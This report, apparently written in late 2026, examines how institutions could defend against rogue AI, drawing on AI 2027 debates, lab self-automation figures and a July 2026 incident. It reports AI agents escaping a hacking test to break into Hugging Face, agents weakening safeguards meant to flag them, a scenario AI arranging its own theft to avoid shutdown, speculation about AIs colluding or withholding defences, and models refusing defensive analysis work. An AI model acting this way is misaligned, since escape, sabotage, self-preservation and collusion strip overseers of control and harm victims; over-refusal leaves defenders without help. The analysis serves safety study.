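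This works for manufacturing, since a robot industry that makes a million machines a month could produce enough lamps for every school and office. It works less well for anything that needs permission. *AI 2027* describes factories growing quickly inside zones where governments have waived the rules, while new medicines move through the US Food and Drug Administration at a pace it calls "excruciatingly slow". Fitting a filter in a block of flats, or giving millions of people a treatment that alters their immune systems, is more like getting a medicine approved than expanding one of those factories. Governments can hurry in an emergency, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines, but in the scenario hardly anybody believes there is an emergency until people start dying.

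More than two years pass between Agent-5's arrival and the attack. A city that started fitting filters in early 2028 might finish in time, if someone persuaded its officials to start and its suppliers weren't working for the attacker.

Buterin names three conditions on which large-scale defence depends:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of one AI.
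- The rogue AI cannot hack everyone's defences and switch them off at once.
- The rogue AI doesn't control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defence.

All three fail in the race ending. Buterin regards the first as a political choice, since governments could all come to rely on one big contractor or mix local and open-source technology. His arguments about software and persuasion are meant to show that the other two need not fail.

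He doesn't promise that people would win. A biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. He hopes for deterrence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk losing it in an attack that could well fail partway.

### Who would make the defenders' tools

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong with his own comments (Kokotajlo 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). His main reply, beside the passage on loyal personal AI, was that in the race ending "humanity never figures out how to make AIs loyal to anyone." Academics or small companies might find a method in 2028, he added, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AI might distract them or lobby for rules that hindered them.

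Kokotajlo answered Buterin's point about the second-strongest AI in the same way. He imagines that by 2028 the leaders have bought up, joined with or crushed their competitors. OpenBrain's AIs and their offshoots would then develop any wearable device that protected people from infection, and would sabotage it where that helped their plans. Another commenter, Abram Demski, made the objection more general. He argued that all the defensive technology would come from AI, and that all the best AIs belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to invent a defence that stood in the way of a takeover, or hand over a poor version.

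The objection would stand even if institutions adopted tools instantly. Suppose the water agency had bought Agent-5 on the day of its release and immediately given it control of the pumps. The agency's tools would be as good as any in existence, but the agency would be helpless. In the earlier formula, L would be zero, but resources that should count towards the defenders' side would count towards the attacker's. An agency still running a three-year-old program might be safer, at least until someone attacked it. Buterin's argument requires at least one capable AI that the defenders have good reason to trust, and faster adoption helps only after they have it.

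Tom Davidson argued in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that withholding defences would be risky for the AI. Suppose OpenBrain's staff asked the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asked human experts for 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI to stop holding back.

Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AI to OpenAI. He said many people would like OpenAI to adopt rules that prevent it from gaining unaccountable power, but it doesn't do most of what outside experts would recommend. Nobody treats this as proof of bad intent, because people disagree about what a reasonable company would do. An AI could likewise run a showy programme of defensive research that left out the projects that mattered. Lukas Finnveden thought OpenBrain's staff would have much more power over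 their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that this would make a difference if the whole company distrusted the AI, but he had pictured leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees.

Davidson's test is most useful where people can recognise a good answer. Human experts can tell if an AI has left out ultraviolet lamps, but not so easily if it has left out something no human has thought of, or if a vaccine design contains a subtle flaw. So the test would protect the simple, familiar defences on Buterin's list better than the science-fiction ones. That is somewhat reassuring, because most of the reduction in transmission he estimates comes from clean air and early isolation.

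#### Whether several AIs would side with each other

If many companies had strong AI, a single rogue system could not control every tool. Demski doubted that this would be enough, because even hundreds of developers would train their models with similar methods on similar data, so the models might share faults. Finnveden added that several rogue AIs would have reason to cooperate against people and divide the spoils.

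Davidson asked why the AIs wouldn't deal with people instead. One AI could betray the others in return for a reward, and people have courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding, whereas the AIs would be proposing to break the law together. Finnveden favoured offering such deals but gave three reasons not to count on them. The AIs could probably find ways to talk to each other. People probably wouldn't make an offer that was both large enough and believable. And if each AI accused the others, people might be unable to work out which was telling the truth. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people could never enforce a bargain with a superintelligence.

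A plot among several AIs fails if one of them defects, so the possibility of betrayal is useful even when no single AI is certain to defect. If each of five AIs had a 20% chance of defecting, independently of the others, the plot would hold about one time in three. Copies of a single model, or models with nearly identical training, would not decide independently, so Demski's point about shared data applies here too.

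#### The objections that do concern delay

Some replies questioned whether defences would be built in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, asked where to find an AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He thought society rarely builds defences before a disaster and often fails to build them even afterwards. Another commenter guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare for a biological attack.

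Kokotajlo also thought that an aligned AI six months behind a rogue one would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lag was tolerable because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years.

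By the earlier formula, a six-month lag makes tools about 2.8 times weaker if capability doubles every four months and 64 times weaker if it doubles monthly. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by autumn 2027, which is reason to fear even a short lag. But the scenario's rogue AI then spends more than two years building factories before it attacks. An honest rival six months behind could use most of that time, which supports Davidson if such a rival exists.

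Kokotajlo conceded that longer timelines leave more room for defence, that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous, and that what really happens will probably be messier than his scenario's ending. He also accepted that Buterin's measures could prevent a total victory in one blow, but a country that survives the first strike can still lose the war. France, for example, might have power stations that no AI could hack and would still face an army of robots from the world's two largest economies.

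### Copying whatever the rogue AI does

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier stated a more general version of the hope behind Buterin's argument. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) supposes that rogue AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. The assumption is that each group can match any strategy the AI could use to gain influence. If so, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and people should keep about 99% of the total.

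The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any move and then follow that strategy herself. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Christiano treats the assumption as a useful starting point and discusses many ways it could fail. The table lists the main ones. He does not sort them by whether they involve delay, so the last column is this report's interpretation.

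| Exception | Why people might fail to copy the AI | Is it a form of delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | People build a powerful AI and it doesn't serve them | Yes, if making it trustworthy only takes longer; no, if nobody can |
| Recklessness | The AI accepts risks of catastrophe that people refuse | Yes, where people stop to test first |
| Coordination | An AI with a simple goal may find allies more easily than people who disagree | Partly, since reaching agreement takes time |
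| Human fragility | A plague kills people and leaves machines running | No, though defences take time to build |
| Persuasion | Someone changes what people want, and their AI serves the new wishes | No |
| Bargaining | An actor that minds destruction less can make stronger threats | No |
| Other aims | People spend resources on living well now, and the AI spends everything on future power | No, it reduces usable resources |
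| Changing values | Later generations may want different things | No |

When the exception is only a delay, a large head start in resources can make up for much of it. *AI 2027* suggests that a self-sufficient robot economy might double every year. If the rogue AI's resources grew at that rate while people's resources stayed constant, it would need more than six and a half years to catch up from 1%. If its resources doubled every three months, it would need about 20 months. This arithmetic doesn't cover a plague or a successful lie, either of which can remove people from the contest while they are still far ahead.

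In the race ending, the assumption fails at the start. People own most of the world's computers on paper, but the rogue AIs run on them. Christiano acknowledged this kind of failure in the comments under his post, worrying that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

In another exchange there, a commenter objected that an aligned AI that respects its user's mistakes will lose to an AI that doesn't. Christiano answered that he meant an AI that understands its user wants to gain resources and stay in control of them, not one that follows narrow instructions like "start a car company". Such an AI could work out a clever plan without waiting for the user to think of it, but it would still have to check with her at times for her to stay in control.

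### Later scenarios from the same group

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published a scenario with closer competition, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* In it, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. One of them, Elaris, produces an AI called Elara-3 that really is aligned. Elaris had fallen behind partly because it kept its models' reasoning readable for longer than its competitors did.

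Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. It then allies with China's leading AI, which is also rogue, and later spreads its own files across the internet. The United States offers other governments 15% of its AI computing power and access to Elara-3. More than a dozen countries refuse, mostly because they don't want to depend on America, and this distrust leads them to use Agent-4, the more dangerous AI.

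The rogue AIs estimate their chance of takeover at 10%, so they settle for a deal in which they leave Earth alone and take three-quarters of the rest of the universe. People survive because they have an aligned AI and more computing power than the other side, roughly as Buterin hoped. Two of the leading AIs also collude against people, as Finnveden feared. Veld observes that an aligned AI that defers to people on important decisions will be slower than one that acts without asking, and may have to give up some moves. The story depends on his optimism about alignment, which he says is greater than the rest of the team's.

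The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is closer to Buterin on policy than *AI 2027* was. It recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI down and check each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the plan also calls for sharing safety-relevant research openly and putting a small fraction of the gains from rapid growth into defensive technology. Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised the plan for spreading information and AI access widely, whereas many safety proposals would restrict the best models to a few laboratories and chosen partners.

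Ten extra years would give slow institutions longer to adopt defences, and each month of delay would do them less harm. The plan would also give researchers time to find out which AIs are trustworthy. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, predicts that people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers.

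## AI companies as the first users of their own models

OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, pulls ahead by using each new model to help build the next. Real AI companies do this too. Their staff can use a model before anyone outside the company, so these companies probably have the shortest adoption lag of any institution. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own work they had handed over to AI.

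### How much of the work the models do

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. In the third quarter, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic had put Claude's share at 80% in June (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

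These figures include code written by Claude regardless of how much direction it needed. If an engineer describes a feature, rejects two attempts and accepts the third, the accepted code still counts as written by Claude.

Writing much more code also doesn't necessarily mean doing much more research. Suppose engineers once spent half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up or replace. If they write only the code that this other work calls for, their output can at most double, as a reader pointed out under a post by Thomas Kwa of METR. A 45-fold increase suggests that Anthropic's engineers now write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered with in 2024, such as quick trials of unlikely ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing only about twice as fast as before, which fits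 this explanation.

Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads is more useful. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

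To produce the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. Claude models were therefore assessing Claude's own work, and both could easily make the same mistake about what Claude had contributed.

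In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) showed how uneven this ability was. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished researchers' tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

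| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned which tasks suit an agent and handed over more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

The differences between kinds of work were larger. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This is plausibly because monitoring mostly involves noticing trouble, while new code has to work with a lot of existing software. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the water agency could trust an agent to monitor its network long before it could trust one to rewrite the software that controls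 the pumps.

Outsiders can check a small part of this account because OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, its programming agent. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced developer without AI would need to reproduce each accepted change. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced work that would have taken such a developer more than 24 hours.

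### Why adoption is so quick there

An AI company avoids or shortens every stage of the delay that the water agency faces.

| Stage | At the water agency | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The agency waits for the developer to sell the model | Staff can use the model before it goes on sale |
| Permission | An engineer has to prove who she is | The company writes the rules itself |
| Purchase | The agency needs a tender and a budget | Managers share out the company's own computers |
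| Authorisation | An official signs for a system she didn't build | The people who decide can ask those who built it |
| Integration | Records are incompatible and pump controllers are old | Code, experiments and messages are already digital |
| Effective use | Staff have to learn which warnings matter | Many of the staff know the tools already |

Quick feedback helps too, because a researcher can often tell within minutes whether a program works. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, she can tell the colleagues who train it. OpenAI says its agents have become good at fixing problems with the company's research systems. Attendance fell in 2026 at the sessions several teams held to help researchers with stuck experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Use has also spread beyond the technical staff. OpenAI found that over a quarter of what employees in business roles did with Codex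 was engineering or coding.

These companies can also afford to use AI heavily. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and $2,400 a day by October, when a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to EconoTimes. Part of the rise may come from a switch to more expensive models. If each of the water agency's six security staff used $2,400 of AI every working day, the agency would spend about $3.6 million a year.

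AI companies have some authorisation rules of their own. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and the company restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra models in the training and experiments that OpenAI tracked fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A company with many models and projects loses little when it restricts one model, unlike an agency that has approved only one tool and has nothing to switch to.

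### Where people still set the pace

At OpenAI, people choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to train a larger system, pause or release one. High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents write. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's engineers likewise spend more of their time directing and reviewing, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

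Human judgement may not remain the bottleneck for long. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's staff already regard agents as a substitute for some colleagues. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents.

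Human attention is scarcest for checking what agents have done. IT之家 describes two monitoring systems at Anthropic. One checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion actions it checked. The other reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week. It passes the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, to human reviewers.

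Having software rank conversations for people to review may be a sensible use of their time if it ranks them well. If it ranks them badly, or an agent interferes with it, people may never see an important conversation. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. AI companies move fast partly because they let machines do most of the checking, and any institution that wanted to match their speed would probably have to do the same.

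### How a capability reaches everyone else

A new capability usually spreads in four steps. The developer's staff use the model first. The developer may then offer it to selected customers, as Anthropic did when it gave some software defenders early access through Project Glasswing. Next, it sells a version with guardrails to the public. Later, a different developer, often in another country, publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, and anyone can then try to remove its guardrails.

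Safety testing lengthens the first step. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal safety tests. OpenAI explained in its September post that it had by then begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and acknowledged that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

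Outsiders therefore waited perhaps a month longer for a better model. If capability doubles every four months, a month's delay makes their tools about 1.2 times weaker, which seems a small loss if it spares them a defender they can't trust. But the developer may still use a model it decides not to sell, so caution about release can widen the gap between the company and everyone else.

The gap between public models and open-weight ones is easier to measure. For each open-weight model, *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures how much earlier a closed model (one whose files the developer keeps private) reached the same score in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model it covers, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of general capability, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Its October report, *Open-weight AI models are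 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

On the Artificial Analysis scores, the gap has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months and was widest around the end of 2024. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten where they were secret. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret tests may better indicate how the models would cope with an unfamiliar network.

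These gaps are the time defenders have between when they can buy a model and when attackers can download an equally capable one. Three to seven months is enough for an AI company, which can start using a model immediately. The water agency, with its 18-month delay, might still be writing its tender when that time runs out.

### How large the private lead is

All these comparisons start from publicly sold models, so they leave out any lead that a company's unreleased models have over its released ones. The full gap between open-weight models and the frontier is that private lead plus the measured gap. If the private lead were three months and the cybersecurity gap six, an open-weight model would be nine months behind the best hacking model in existence. With capability doubling every four months, the best model would be nearly five times as capable.

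The public evidence on the private lead is indirect. METR came closest to measuring it, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

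This estimate of speed shows that the gap between the best unreleased model and the best released one matters more than it used to. At twice the speed, a three-month private lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead did before. The estimate doesn't measure how many months long the gap is.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable motive for a company worried about a race, but it means governments and other outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

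In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one would have thought the company was further from a factor of 2 than it was.

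Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its share filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

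Outsiders also learn about a company's internal position late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but says those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. Capability may have doubled in that time, so a government that waited for the review would have been responding to models that Anthropic had probably since improved on.

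### Whether outsiders gain from the lead

AI companies could use a new model to look for flaws in widely used software, and help repair them, before selling the model to people who might exploit those flaws. A water agency, for example, would then only need to install a patch, which is far less work than adopting an AI agent. OpenAI similarly argues that capable, aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents.

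If the agency does need an agent of its own, a developer can help only with the early stages. Suppose waiting for release and permission takes four of the agency's 18 months. Immediate access would then halve its disadvantage, from a factor of about 23 to about 11. The other 14 months depend on budgets, officials and old machinery, which AI companies don't control.

An AI company's head start in using its own models is dangerous if the rogue AI is one of its unreleased models. Outside defenders would have no experience of what the model can do, and the company's staff might be relying on copies of the model they were trying to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company.

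A long private period before release gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can buy or download a similar model, but it also extends the time when only the company's staff and their AI monitors are watching the model. Outside evaluators could reduce this conflict if they had access before release. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access like that of its own risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. Their usefulness will depend partly on how much the company allows them to publish.

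Slower development would help too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked for a voluntary one along with mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At half the pace, the agency's 18-month delay would leave its tools about 5 times weaker than the best, instead of 23 times, even if the agency changed nothing. Evaluators would also have longer to study each model before a more capable one replaced it.

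## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. This is one of very few cases in which an institution has used AI to defend itself against AI agents that nobody had told to attack it.

### How Hugging Face found and stopped the agents

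Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack began on Thursday 9 July and ended on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the agents moved through several of its internal systems over the weekend. The company published the disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were.

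Hugging Face uses a language model to sort warnings from its security systems, and the model raised the alarm when several warnings together pointed to a break-in. It is not clear which day this happened. Hugging Face wrote on the Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on about Saturday 11 July.

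Staff closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, removed the agents from the affected machines and rebuilt those machines. They replaced the stolen passwords and keys, and began replacing others as a precaution. They also changed the alarm system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that a warning went unread for a while that weekend, as one would at the water agency if nobody could act before Monday.

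The defence limited the damage but didn't prevent it. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, saw some internal data and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face then used its own AI agents to work out what the attacking agents had done. Its agents analyzed the full record of the attack, which contained more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the passwords and keys that the attacking agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

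That is plausible. If a person needed one minute per event, 17,000 events would take about 280 hours, or roughly six working days for the water agency's team of six. Until they finished, they wouldn't know which passwords were still safe. Forlini reports that most of the agents' actions failed, but somebody still has to read the record of each action to find out whether it did. A defender without AI therefore loses a lot of time to an attacker that makes thousands of attempts, even if few of them work.

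### When OpenAI noticed

AI companies adopt new models faster than anyone else, but OpenAI was slower than Hugging Face to notice what its own agents were doing. The dates below come from Axios, Forlini and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue |
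| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its account |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the incident has affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
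| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal model involved |

The two companies connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face almost by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords or keys among files that its agents had stored, and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Until OpenAI's warning, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had believed that his staff caught the attack before the people behind it could join in, but there were no people behind it.

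In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fits the alert of 19 July, but by then the attack had been over for six days and public for three. That same day, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, which they probably couldn't have done if OpenAI had stopped the tests a week earlier.

Better tools would not have fixed this, because a tool did flag the problem in June and the people who received the alert decided that the test could go on, much as the committee in *AI 2027* chose to continue after Agent-3's warning. They had some excuse, since OpenAI had asked these agents to hack things, and suspicious behaviour stands out less in a hacking test than on the servers of a company that isn't running one. OpenAI had also left off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full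 ability. It later conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Why the best models refused to help

Before it used an open-weight model, Hugging Face sent the attack records to frontier models that run on their developers' computers, but those models' guardrails blocked the requests. Forlini reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work."

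The records were full of real attack commands and harmful code. As in the case of the water agency's engineer, the guardrails couldn't distinguish a responder from a criminal who wanted to adapt and reuse the code.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might refuse both of them. Suppose one in every 100 such requests comes from an attacker. Refusing them all is better if helping one attacker does more than 99 times as much harm as helping one defender does good. A developer could reasonably believe this, since one attacker with a good tool can strike many organisations. But if the developer checks identities, and this cuts the attackers' share to one in 10,000, refusing is better only if the harm is more than about 10,000 times the benefit. A developer that knows its users can therefore be far more permissive, even if it considers hacking just as dangerous.

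Anthropic also had a recent reason to be strict. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, the Trump administration used export controls in June to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after reports that someone had found a way around Fable's guardrails on hacking. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until it could give assurances about that model's guardrails. A developer in this position can lose its market if it refuses too few requests, whereas the main risk of refusing too many is annoying some customers.

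Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for the analysis. It ran the model on its own machines, so no attack data or stolen passwords left the company. Hugging Face has not said how long it spent on the refused requests.

Running a model from an unrelated developer had another advantage, which Hugging Face couldn't have known about at the time. If it had picked GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, it would have been relying on one of the models that carried out the attack. This probably wouldn't have mattered here, but it could matter a great deal with a rogue AI that had reason to mislead the investigators.

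### What the weaker model cost

Press accounts rated GLM 5.2 highly. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) put it level with Fable 5, and Forlini cites a comparison with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But in the measurements described earlier, GLM 5.2 was 3.4 months behind the best closed models on general tests, and open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Capability doubles every four months, so GLM 5.2 was between 1.8 and 3.4 times weaker than the best model on sale. The gap to the attackers was probably larger, since one of them was an internal OpenAI model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

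There is no sign that this gap did Hugging Face much harm. Attack records are easy to divide among agents, because one can read Saturday morning's events while another reads the afternoon's. In this work, extra copies of a weaker model can make up for a good deal of its weakness, though they help less against an intruder who is still inside.

However, the evidence that GLM 5.2 did the job well comes mainly from the company that used it. A stronger model might have found something GLM 5.2 missed, or finished sooner. Researchers could test this by giving the same records to several models and comparing what each finds.

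### The dispute over guardrails

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the developers. Delangue was harsher in person, telling Forlini that tools which may refuse to examine harmful code, or get a user's account flagged, are dangerous to depend on during an incident. He has an interest in that conclusion because his company's business is built around open models, but he was also describing his own recent experience.

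Others went further. David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) agreed, but accepted that models should refuse clearly criminal requests and requests for detailed ways to hurt people. The programmer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software.

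Sacks's argument works well for tasks that open-weight models can do, such as explaining the records of a past attack. A guardrail on a hosted model then stops only those attackers who can't or won't run their own, and it gets in the way of every honest user. The argument works badly for tasks that only the best models can do, and finding unknown flaws in widely used software is closer to this kind. Refusing these tasks keeps the ability away from attackers until open-weight models catch up, and defenders can use those months to make repairs. The Hugging Face case is therefore a good reason to relax guardrails on analysis but not on attack.

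The attack also doesn't show that guardrails fail to stop attackers. Forrester's *An AI security facepalm* points out that the attacking models were running with reduced refusals because OpenAI wanted to measure their full offensive ability, while Hugging Face was dealing with the strict version. A criminal using an ordinary account would also have gotten the strict version. The fear of misuse is also well founded. Earlier in July, the security company Sysdig announced that it had documented the first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent.

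Some American politicians and officials would like to keep Chinese models, like the one Hugging Face used, out of the country, partly because a developer could hide flaws in them. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, grants that the danger is real but observes that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that refused its requests. Running a model on your own machines stops it from sending data elsewhere, but the model could still have been trained to overlook a particular intruder, so a defender who relies on one should have some other way to check important findings.

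### Getting approved before an attack

Developers' main answer to this problem is to relax the guardrails for users whose identity they have verified. Both large American developers were already doing so by July. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April, and two weeks later OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI says its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, offers more capable and permissive tools in exchange for identity checks, limits on use, and closer oversight.

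In July, Anthropic's programme had one level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models, according to the company's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. It did not cover Fable, so approval would have helped Hugging Face with only one of the two kinds of model it tried. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its own programme by 21 July, the day after the two companies connected their investigations. Few victims could expect such prompt attention from a developer whose models had attacked them.

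Critics objected to letting AI companies choose who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that these companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* adds that a few hundred organisations had access to the most capable American models for cyber defence, and that whoever drew up the access lists could not foresee who would be attacked next.

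On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its single level with three. The table follows the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing harmful code, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, to test them | Organisations | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
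| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews in depth with the US government | None |

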